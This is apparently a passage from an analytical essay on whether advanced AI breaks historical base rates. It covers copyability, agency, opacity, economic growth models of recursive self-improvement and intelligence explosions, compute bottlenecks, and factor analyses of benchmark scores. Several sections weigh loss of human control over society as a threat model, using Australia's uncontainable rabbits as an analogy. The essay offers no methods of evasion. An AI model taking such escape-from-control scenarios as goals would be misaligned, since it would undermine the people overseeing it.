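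There are marginal exceptions, such as chip-design software. *ai is not normal technology* adds protein structure prediction, where human methods levelled off at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. These cases are too few and too recent to have affected the long-run figures.

A bigger problem is that the premise weakens some base rates much more than others. The pattern of ideas getting harder to find might well change if machines did the research, but farmers would have doubted hybrid corn just as much if a machine had invented it. To weaken the base rate for diffusion, machines would also have to take over the decision to adopt, or offer something that cautious people accept much faster.

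### Precedents in combination

The precedents for the second premise are lathes, corn, spreadsheets, trading companies and aspirin. Each had only one or two of the features, so they leave open whether several weak features together could break the old patterns even if no general cognitive capability produced them.

Australia's rabbits are a test case from biology. In 1859 Thomas Austin released a couple of dozen of them in Victoria for hunting. They made copies of themselves, chose their own routes and had no designer who could explain them. By the 1920s there were billions. Western Australia built a fence more than a thousand miles long, but the rabbits got past it. In 1950 scientists released a virus that killed most of them, but the survivors' descendants developed resistance.

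The combination was clearly worse than any one feature would have been alone. People never regained full control of the rabbits, but they stayed in control of Australia because the rabbits could not understand the virus or identify who had released it. This supports the second premise for a loss of human control over society, the largest break with the past. It supports the premise less well for accidents, since the old pattern of learning safely from them was already breaking down.

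### What follows from general cognitive capability

The automation of invention follows almost by definition. Research is mental work, so a machine that could do most mental work at human level could do most of the work of inventing. It might still need people to come up with the hardest ideas and do the laboratory work.

Recursive improvement follows in part from general cognitive capability. Good's argument shows that a capable enough machine could improve its own design, but not that the improvements would keep accelerating. Yudkowsky thinks they probably would, but he also sketches an "intelligence fizzle", in which engineers build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann after the easy discoveries are gone. Millions of copies achieve only slightly more than one would and aren't worth their cost, and life goes on much as before. In that scenario, general cognitive capability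 arrives without self-sustaining acceleration.

People often treat related claims as one in this way. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates the claim that AGI will emerge suddenly from the claim that its abilities will then change explosively. People tend to combine the two, but AGI could arrive gradually and then improve very fast, or arrive suddenly and then level off.

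Agency is a short step from general cognitive capability. Yudkowsky imagines a system that can say how many paperclips each action would produce. Connecting it to machinery that carries out the best action creates an agent that pursues paperclips, and the better the system's answers, the more powerful the agent. Somebody still has to make the connection, but there is a financial incentive to do so, because a system that finishes a job is worth more than one that explains how to do it.

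Copyability and opacity don't follow from general cognitive capability. People have that capability, and nobody can copy them. AI systems are copyable because they are software and opaque because of how developers make them, and both were true long before anyone thought AI could do most of a person's work. So the third premise holds for the automation of invention, is roughly right for agency and the possibility of recursive improvement, and is wrong for copyability and opacity.

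### Whether copyability is a separate reason

The second premise is that each feature has a precedent once general cognitive capability is removed from it. We can also run this test in reverse. A machine that could do any mental work a good professional can do, but that cost ten billion dollars and could never be copied, would add only one good professional to the world. Billions of people already have general cognitive capability, so on its own that capability has more precedent than anything else discussed here.

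By this test, the unprecedented thing about AI is that it both does mental work and can be copied cheaply by its owners. Copyability therefore matters more than the one-claim argument implies, at least for growth.

The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky illustrates the same point. Both started from machines that can do what people do. In Hanson's account, copying these minds brings rapid growth even if they get no cleverer. Yudkowsky thought this focus on copying left out almost everything interesting. He noted that nine women can't have a baby in one month, and that no number of chimpanzees can do a human's thinking. He expected faster or larger minds to matter more than additional ones, and better-designed minds to matter most.

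Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean the modeler thinks it's negligible. If minds proved impossible to improve, Hanson's argument from copyability would still hold but most of Yudkowsky's argument from recursive improvement would fail, so these are different reasons to distrust base rates, even for people who agree about general cognitive capability.

A defender of the one-claim argument has a good answer, however. Nobody doubts that AI systems can be copied, since existing ones already can be. A forecaster who is unsure whether machines will reach general cognitive capability can still be sure that they will be software if they do. So although copyability is a separate cause of the break, it adds almost no uncertainty of its own, and a forecaster can fold it into a single claim about copyable general cognitive capability. The cost of running each copy is still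 uncertain, and a copy that costs more to run than a worker's wages won't replace many workers.

A forecaster should treat opacity separately from the other features in any forecast about human control or accidents, because developers may yet remove it without making their systems less capable.

One might also object that general cognitive capability isn't a single thing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to rank species on one scale. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answers with a parody paper that uses the same reasoning against the possibility of a machine larger than a human. It can be unclear which of two things is larger, as with a person and a forty-foot snake six inches wide, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person, and Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew. This reply supports the possibility of a machine that beats people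 at nearly everything. It gives less support to the possibility of a machine that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, which might have some of the five features without the rest.

### Self-improvement in the debate over "normal" technology

Alexander's remark comes from a 2025 exchange that shows which claim the argument relies on in practice. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that April, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to be as transformative as electricity or the internet, and its effects to be just as gradual. Alexander replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, depicts AI progress speeding up dramatically within a few years.

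Alexander calls the main disagreement "paradigmatic". He expects AI to enter a loop of recursive improvement within two to ten years and become capable enough to make most of the other side's doubts irrelevant. He is puzzled that Narayanan and Kapoor treat the loop as "something of a sideshow". Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, also presents self-improvement as the main ground for expecting AI to break with precedent, noting that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets".

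Alexander also responds to a survey by Narayanan and Kapoor of about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. They found that most still used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Alexander replies that an institution had to buy and install each of those tools and teach people to use it, whereas anyone can type a question into a chatbot. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says it spread so quickly because it is general and humanlike.

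In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) dispute the speed of the change. They point to an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys measure different things, so neither shows how fast doctors are changing the way they work.

Alexander also has a fallback argument that relies on copyability and speed but not on recursive improvement. Even if AI never far exceeds the brightest humans, he writes, we would still face minds that match them, run many times faster and are "mass-produceable at will".

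Alexander has three arguments, from the loop, from generality and from copies, and each would lose most of its force if AI never acquired general cognitive capability. A loop confined to AI research would not answer sceptics' doubts about medicine or law. Even if the loop produced generally better models, this might not be obvious quickly, and *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a scenario in which automated research makes AI advance much faster and most of the public doesn't notice, at least early on. Alexander needs the loop mainly as a route to very capable models, and if labs reached the same models by spending more on hardware, most of his case would still hold.

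Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion doesn't depend on self-improvement, because many limits on AI lie outside the systems and a better technical design can't remove them. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) gives the example of new medicines, whose clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work.

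He also treats recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that can do a range of economically valuable tasks, and superintelligence as four different dimensions, none of which implies any other. This only partly succeeds as an objection to the third premise. A system that improves AI may be poor at everything else, but the premise concerns the reverse inference, from broad ability to AI research, and a system that matched good researchers in every field would be able to do AI research.

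Alexander tries to show that some limits that seem to come from the outside world really come from the AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor had contrasted AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because each round of learning had to happen on real roads at acceptable risk. Alexander points out that teenagers learn to drive on the same roads in a few months. He argues that the cars took longer because they needed far more examples than a person does, and that a better system would need fewer.

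This is persuasive for driving but less so for a drug trial that measures five-year survival, which takes five years whoever designs it. A cleverer designer might, however, run fewer failed trials first. Other limits depend on permission, and Alexander expects superintelligent systems to help labs influence the bureaucracies that grant it.

The exchange therefore depends on the claim that machines will have at least general cognitive capability and the claim that such machines will remove the limits around them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put AI's transformative potential and its downstream bottlenecks on separate axes and take both seriously. So theahura goes too far in reducing the debate to whether AI can do everything people can do, because someone could grant that it can and still expect decades of slow change. None of the five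 features amounts to the claim about limits, so a forecaster could consider all five without considering that claim.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't treat the outside limits as certain to hold. In a footnote to their guide, they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gives self-improvement as an example. He adds in an online note that "full" self-improvement, with no people left in the process, could break the balance between human and AI agency. Self-improvement is therefore at least a partial crux for them, because it raises the chance that the limits fail.

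The limits also protect some patterns better than others. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case for gradual change in jobs depends on that process, but their case about misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. A very capable AI system could therefore break the pattern of learning safely from accidents even if technology still diffused slowly.

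## Recursive improvement, copying and automated invention in growth models

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that recursive improvement would make them more likely to be wrong, so it matters what recursive improvement requires. In economists' models, recursive improvement, copyability and the automation of invention are parts of a single loop, and you can remove one and work out what the others achieve without it.

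### The ideas feedback loop

Two records of economic growth point in different directions. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Total world output, on the other hand, has sped up enormously. Its growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. A forecaster who takes a base rate from incomes expects about 2% a year until 2100, while one who extends the curve for world output expects 30% a year within a few decades. (One curve that fits the long record well reaches infinity by 2047, which is a good reason to ask what produced a curve before extending it.)

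Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) offered one explanation for both records. For most of history, new ideas raised output, which was largely food. More food let more people survive, and more people had more ideas. Economists call this the ideas feedback loop. It sped up over time because ideas don't run out with use. If you double the farms and the farmers, output doubles, and if the farmers also have better methods, it more than doubles.

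The loop ended around 1880, when people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they got richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people. New ideas kept appearing, but growth stopped speeding up and settled near 2% a year.

AI systems that could do research would restore a feedback that existed before 1880, when extra output led to more births and so to more people with ideas. Extra output would pay for more copies of the AI systems, which would produce more ideas and raise output further. This undercuts the 2% base rate because the 2% record depended on extra output not producing extra researchers. Lucas undercut the Phillips curve in the same way, by arguing that a past relationship can fail when the conditions behind it change.

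The historical evidence for the loop is suggestive. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had long been isolated from one another and found that ranking them by population in 10,000 BCE gave exactly the same order as ranking them by technology in 1500. But five regions is a small sample, and Davidson notes that Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate. Many economists think growth took one big step up around the industrial revolution instead of accelerating smoothly, and the ancient figures are too uncertain to settle the question.

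Davidson concluded that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He also found stagnation highly plausible, because the number of researchers will grow more slowly as population growth slows. A forecaster who accepts this account has reason to doubt that 2% growth will last, even if AI does little to speed it up.

### The research equation

Most recent models of AI progress start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

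dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, here the quality of AI methods, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research output, the amount of useful research being done at a given time. If only people do research, R is just the number of researchers. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. β is greater than 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. δ is a constant that sets the units.

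Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ R^λ / A^β. As technology improves, the denominator grows, so growth slows unless R keeps rising, which is the old pattern of ideas getting harder to find.

Now suppose machines can do everything a researcher does, but nobody can copy them. A lab with 1,000 researchers acquires 1,000 such machines, which doubles R. If λ and β both equal 1, the growth rate doubles at once. Then ideas get harder to find, and by the time the technology is twice as good, the growth rate has fallen back to its original level. It keeps falling after that, because better technology doesn't bring more researchers. The lab has gained a lead over its rivals, but its progress isn't accelerating.

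(In this equation, a second machine and one machine running twice as fast are the same thing, so "copyable" here covers both.)

### Copies that can do only some of the work

Next, let the lab make as many copies as it likes, but suppose they can do only some research tasks. People still have to do the rest, such as deciding which results to believe. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, worked out the most that such a lab could achieve. Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do. Let σ measure how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. At σ = 0 it can't do so at all, just as extra wheels don't make up for a missing engine. However many copies the lab runs, its research output can't exceed

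(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what its human researchers would produce alone.

Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, so the exponent is about −2.56. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited copies multiply research output by at most about 5.9. If it can do 90%, they multiply it by at most about 370. In the first case, people stop doing the automated half of the work and give twice as much attention to the other half, which doubles output. At σ = 0, the lab would gain nothing beyond that doubling. The remaining factor of about three comes from abundant AI work partly making up for scarce human work.

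The ceiling is very sensitive to σ, which nobody has measured well for AI research. Tadepalli allows σ to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.83. With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is 10 times human output at σ = 0 and about 760,000 times at σ = 0.83, so the figure of 370 deserves little weight. The formula's more important implication is that the ceiling is finite as long as people must do some fixed share of the tasks.

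A lab with a limited number of copies produces less than the ceiling. The table gives research output, calculated from Tadepalli's formula with σ = 0.61, as a multiple of what the people would produce alone. The left-hand column counts AI researchers by the number of humans whose work they could do.

| AI researchers per human researcher | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
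| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 210 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 |

A thousand AI researchers per human researcher is plausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many expert-level AI researchers a leading company could run. It divides the amount of text OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the amount an AI system generates on a task that takes a person a working day. The result is around 20 million, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems do.

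Tadepalli separates research into tasks because treating it as a single quantity would imply that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, an argument similar to Yudkowsky's remark about chimpanzees. In his model, no number of copies of an AI can make up for a task that AI can't do.

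### Both together

Finally, suppose that AI can do every research task and that labs can copy it. The number of AI researchers a lab can run is then its computing hardware, C, multiplied by how efficiently its software uses that hardware. If A measures this efficiency, then R = C × A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts this into the research equation and gets

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

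A 1% improvement in technology makes further progress about β% harder, but it also lets the same chips run 1% more AI researchers, who speed up discovery by about λ%. If λ is greater than β, progress keeps accelerating on its own.

The model produces this result when it includes both automated invention and copyability, provided that λ exceeds β. Recursive improvement is not a separate assumption in this model, so a forecaster who has already allowed for the other two features should add only the question of whether λ is large enough.

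Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in the *amount* of labour, rather than machines getting cleverer, since the same kind of researcher gets cheaper to run. The copying that Hanson emphasises therefore drives the recursive improvement that Yudkowsky emphasises. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, because a lab could also use its research effort to make the machines more intelligent.

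The acceleration requires the ratio λ/β to be above 1. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but the uncertainty is wide, and in two of the areas the plausible range extends below 1. They calculate that if the ratio stayed at the central estimates and nothing else interfered, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

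That calculation uses an average λ of 1.40, although other models cap λ at 1 on the grounds that twice as many researchers can't be more than twice as productive. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, the year and a half becomes about two years. So the timing depends somewhat on λ itself, but whether there is any acceleration depends on the ratio.

### Two conditions for acceleration

Real labs are somewhere between these cases. AI can do a growing share of research tasks, and the copies are getting cheaper to run. Tadepalli models this with two rates of return, both of which must be above 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

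The efficiency return is the number of times the AI workforce on a fixed set of chips doubles when total research to date doubles. If it is below 1, each doubling of research increases the workforce by too little for the next doubling to happen as quickly. Automating more tasks doesn't help, because the same AI workforce is then spread over more of them.

The capability return is the number of times the ceiling on research output doubles when total research to date doubles. If it is below 1, the lab has plenty of automated researchers waiting for people to do the remaining tasks. "Capability" here means the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, not general cognitive ability. A system that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, not more capable.

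For efficiency, Tadepalli compares how fast AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance (about 2.5-fold a year) with how fast AI lab staff has grown (about 2.4-fold a year). The return is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli measures capability with tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to better software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. His estimate of the capability return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

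This second estimate assumes that a task's length determines its difficulty. In the model, AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. But a ten-minute decision about which of two projects to abandon may be harder to automate than a week of coding. If so, part of the human share will shrink much more slowly than we would expect from the time horizons.

Both central estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency is only just above. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from its plausible range. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them, the capability condition in 85%, and both together in 49%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an acceleration, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and the data are poor. His firmer result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of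 the simulations.

The forecast therefore depends mostly on how fast the computation needed to run AI falls, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of more than ten. The lowest estimate leaves out improvements that bring larger gains at larger scales. With that estimate, the efficiency return would be about 0.1, and a self-improvement loop on fixed hardware would die out.

Evidence of faster growth in time horizons would matter much less. Chan and colleagues estimate that time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024, which is faster than Tadepalli assumes. Using this estimate would raise the capability return, which is already well above 1, but would not change the efficiency return.

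### The strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output changes when its input changes by 1%, and the strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities. A strength above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration. If any of the elasticities is zero, the strength of the loop is also zero.

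They put the return to research effort at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the effect of better algorithms on capability at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI benchmarks into one score. The remaining step, from capability to research productivity, therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

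Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at the company reported that a recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. For the loop to sustain itself, the reported gain would have had to be about ninefold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, in which case the true figure is lower than 9%. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and they also think each point has been adding more lately, so the current figure could be higher.

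A gain of 9% where 15% is needed gives the loop a strength of about 0.6. Each improvement then produces a further 0.6 of itself, then 0.36, and so on. If people and hardware keep growing at a steady rate, the total is 1/(1 − 0.6), so in the long run AI progress is 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop. At a strength of 0.9, it would be ten times as fast. A forecaster can therefore reject self-sustaining acceleration and still expect AI progress to speed up a lot.

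Reports from inside the labs are hard to interpret for the same reason. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

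Tadepalli's ceiling suggests why so much AI-written code might have so little visible effect. If, for illustration, writing code is 30% of research work and AI takes over all of it, research output rises at most 2.5-fold. Staff at leading labs have been growing by about that much every year, so the gain equals roughly one extra year of hiring. If it arrived gradually over several years, it would be hard to see in an index that was already rising.

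Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he described recursive improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Faisal notes that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the loop runs on its own (*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

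The two accounts are in some tension, since the October report credited computing power and organisation for Argon's score. They could both be right if the loop is real but weaker than 1. I'd give more weight to the October report because it rests on a measured index, while Kavukcuoglu's remark is an executive's judgment about his own products.

### Experiments, time and chips

The models so far have treated research as thinking. AI research also needs chips for experiments, and if thinking can't make up for a shortage of experiments, millions of AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether it can by looking at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace people with chips, it should buy many more chips per person when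 computing gets cheaper relative to wages.

Measured by raw computing power, the companies used more computing relative to researchers as computing got cheaper. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, and anything above 1 means that one input can readily replace the other. But AI models grew enormously over those years, and so did the experiments needed to learn about them. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted experiments at the scale of each company's largest models, the estimate fell to about zero, which means that extra thinking is no use without extra experiments. The estimate fell because the price of a full-sized experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing itself got cheaper.

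The two results imply opposite forecasts. If thinking can replace experiments, the condition for acceleration is the familiar one, λ greater than β. If it can't, progress at a lab with a fixed stock of chips accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, and if β were negative, people could have set off an explosion without AI.

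They can't tell from their data which of the two is right. They had 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so his 49% figure holds only if experiments aren't the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question whether they are, because researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments and might get better at it.

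Time is another limit that extra researchers can't remove. Yudkowsky's series of 18 months, then 9, then 4.5 adds up to a finite total only because each round takes half as long as the one before. Ord proves more generally that, however large the improvements get, progress can't become infinite by a finite date unless the time each round takes shrinks towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Methods such as repeatedly improving the same model after its main training may shorten the rounds, but nobody knows by how much.

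Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. He multiplies the gain from better AI by the fraction of it that survives testing and deployment, then divides by the rate at which progress gets harder. The loop amplifies improvements if the result is above 1. If the result is 1.5 and a round takes six months, an improvement grows by at most half every six months, however many researchers the lab adds. More money or chips would speed up progress but would not change whether the result is above 1.

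AI systems could create a second loop by designing better chips, which would run more AI systems. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, models this kind of feedback among several technologies and gives the condition for the whole network to accelerate.

Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.6% and hardware progress by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.6% and software progress by 0.5%. Neither technology can sustain an acceleration by itself, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so they accelerate together.

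According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and his co-authors find that automating hardware and software research fast enough could in principle set off an explosion, even if some tasks are hard to automate. The hardware half would probably be slow, since new chips need factories that take years to build. Burtsev finds the same effect among AI labs that learn from one another, where each lab's own feedback loop can be below 1 while the industry's is above 1.

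### What the models imply for counting

How much copyability counts as a reason to expect a break depends on how much of invention AI can automate, and the reverse is also true. In the table of research output, going from 10 to 1,000 AI researchers per human raises output by about a third if AI can do half the tasks, but nineteenfold if it can do 90%. Going from half the tasks to 90% makes no difference with one AI researcher per human, but raises output about 36-fold with a thousand. A forecaster who triples the odds once for each feature ignores this dependence, because that method gives each feature the same weight regardless of the others.

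Cunningham and colleagues multiply the steps of the loop, while Tadepalli takes the lower of two returns. A forecaster could reach different conclusions from the two methods. When the steps are multiplied, a 10% improvement in any of them strengthens the loop by 10%, but when the weakest step sets the loop's strength, improving any other step has no effect.

Tadepalli's mathematics shows how the two approaches fit together. In the short run, research output responds to something like a weighted average of efficiency and capability, so progress on either helps. As technology advances, the weight shifts towards whichever is improving more slowly, until only that one matters. Multiplying is therefore the better guide to the next year or two, while looking for the weakest link is better for judging whether an acceleration would last.

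On either view, the features aren't separate reasons to expect self-sustaining acceleration. Someone who is certain of copyability, thinks the automation of invention likely and doubts that λ/β is high enough has one reason to expect it, and that reason is about as doubtful as its most doubtful part.

The strengths of separate loops do add. Even if the software loop falls short, a forecaster has some reason to expect acceleration from the chip design loop and from the loop in which AI earns money that pays for more computers. These two loops deserve extra weight, but they aren't fully separate, because they rely on many of the same AI abilities.

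The same caution applies to the models. Tadepalli, Chan and colleagues, and Whitfill and Wu all use versions of Jones's equation, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, calibrate a closely related one. Several of the papers also use the same estimates of algorithmic progress. If ideas in AI research don't get harder to find as smoothly as the equation assumes, most of these results will be wrong for the same reason.

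## Whether AI abilities, agency and opacity rise together

The one-claim argument depends on general cognitive capability being roughly one quantity. If it is, a system that gets better at research should also get better at law and medicine, and should gain the other features too. If abilities develop separately, the five features could appear years apart, and some might never appear.

Current AI systems allow a partial test of whether abilities, agency and opacity rise together. Companies have released hundreds of models of very different strength, and testers have given many of them the same exams.

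### How many abilities are in the scores

Principal component analysis starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each exam, with the columns rescaled to have the same average and the same spread. It then finds the weighted average of the columns that separates the models most widely, which is called the first component. The first component's share of the variance (the total spread in the table) measures how much of the difference between models a single number can capture. The method then finds a second weighted average, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variance, and so on until none is left.

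If k exams all correlate with one another to the same degree r, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1) r) / k.

If twelve exams are uncorrelated, r is 0 and the first component holds about 8% of the variance. If r is 0.3, it holds 36%, so the first component can hold a third of the variance even when the exams are only weakly correlated.

Scores on AI benchmarks are much more strongly correlated than that. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed the 96 model configurations, each a single model at one effort setting, that had scores on all twelve of its chosen benchmarks. These covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, following instructions and paid professional work. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The formula gives a first component with 81% of the variance at that correlation, and the actual share was 79%.

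Other researchers have run similar analyses. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single dominant factor across ten benchmarks, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a larger one across five. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, analyzes the benchmarks behind the group's Capabilities Index. The first component gives every benchmark a positive weight, and most of the weights are similar. *CogBattery* (2026) used tasks like those psychologists give to people.

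| Study | Scores | Share held by the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 5 benchmarks, 19 models | 90% |
| Zhu | 12 benchmarks, 96 configurations | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 benchmarks, 156 models | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half |
| *CogBattery* | Psychological tasks, 54 models | 39% |

Zhu and the neuropsychological study both use scores from the leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so as evidence they are close to being a single study.

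The first component's share also depends on the choice of exams. It is smallest on psychological tasks, which AI companies have little reason to train for. Models' scores on the component still correlated strongly with their size (0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters), so larger models did better on most of the tasks. But analysis of the same data found two abilities when it used every measure and one when it used only the twelve main ones.

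### Why one factor appears

AI benchmarks could be correlated because later models are better at nearly everything, just as children's height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. When he removed the part of each score that release date could predict and repeated the analysis, the leading factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. However, the data are consistent with anything from no fall to a fall of more than 30 points. Zhu also notes that the part he removed includes real progress, because later models have better data and training.

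Even so, a single number predicts a lot. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the rest. For the four benchmarks of paid work and tool use, a model's average on the other exams explained 77% of the variation. Describing each model with three numbers instead of one raised that to 81%, although the advantage disappeared when he used a different family of statistical methods. So the scores probably reflect more than one ability, but the extra ones add little to the predictions.

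Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same table. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay for each one separately. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else, fits the contingent world. Early language models looked more like the deep one, because training them to predict the next word of ordinary web text improved them at many tasks that had previously needed specialised systems.

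The difference matters a great deal to the one-claim argument. In a deep world, a system that can do AI research will soon be able to do drug research too, whereas in a contingent world it might not, unless somebody also pays to develop that ability.

Epoch AI's second component is weak evidence for contingency. It has benchmarks of computer use and office work at one end and benchmarks of video understanding and very hard mathematics at the other. The five models highest on it were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was at the opposite extreme. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and its models hadn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI puts little weight on this, since the component barely stood out from what random data would give.

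Claude has since caught up in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. This doesn't show whether AI abilities rise together, because Anthropic may have trained Claude hard on mathematics, or a rise in general ability may have improved its mathematics too.

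Krakauer thinks the general factor has been breaking up. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released since September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. The later group has only four models, so the drop could easily be chance. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores were.

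### Uneven levels

A model can be much better at some tasks than others even when the first component is large, because rescaling the columns removes the differences between their average scores. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower at reading clock faces than at algebra, the first component would explain 100% of the variance, even though every model would be much worse at reading clocks.

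To see the levels of AI abilities, you have to compare models with people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

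Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had already failed, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy things in general. But the weakness in vision is real. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer reliably, and models showed consistent weaknesses on them too.

Small failure rates matter more when a system works alone. Suppose a job has 50 steps, a system gets each step right 97% of the time, and nobody corrects the errors. It will finish the job correctly about 22% of the time. A system that detects and corrects its own mistakes does much better, so it matters whether a system can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

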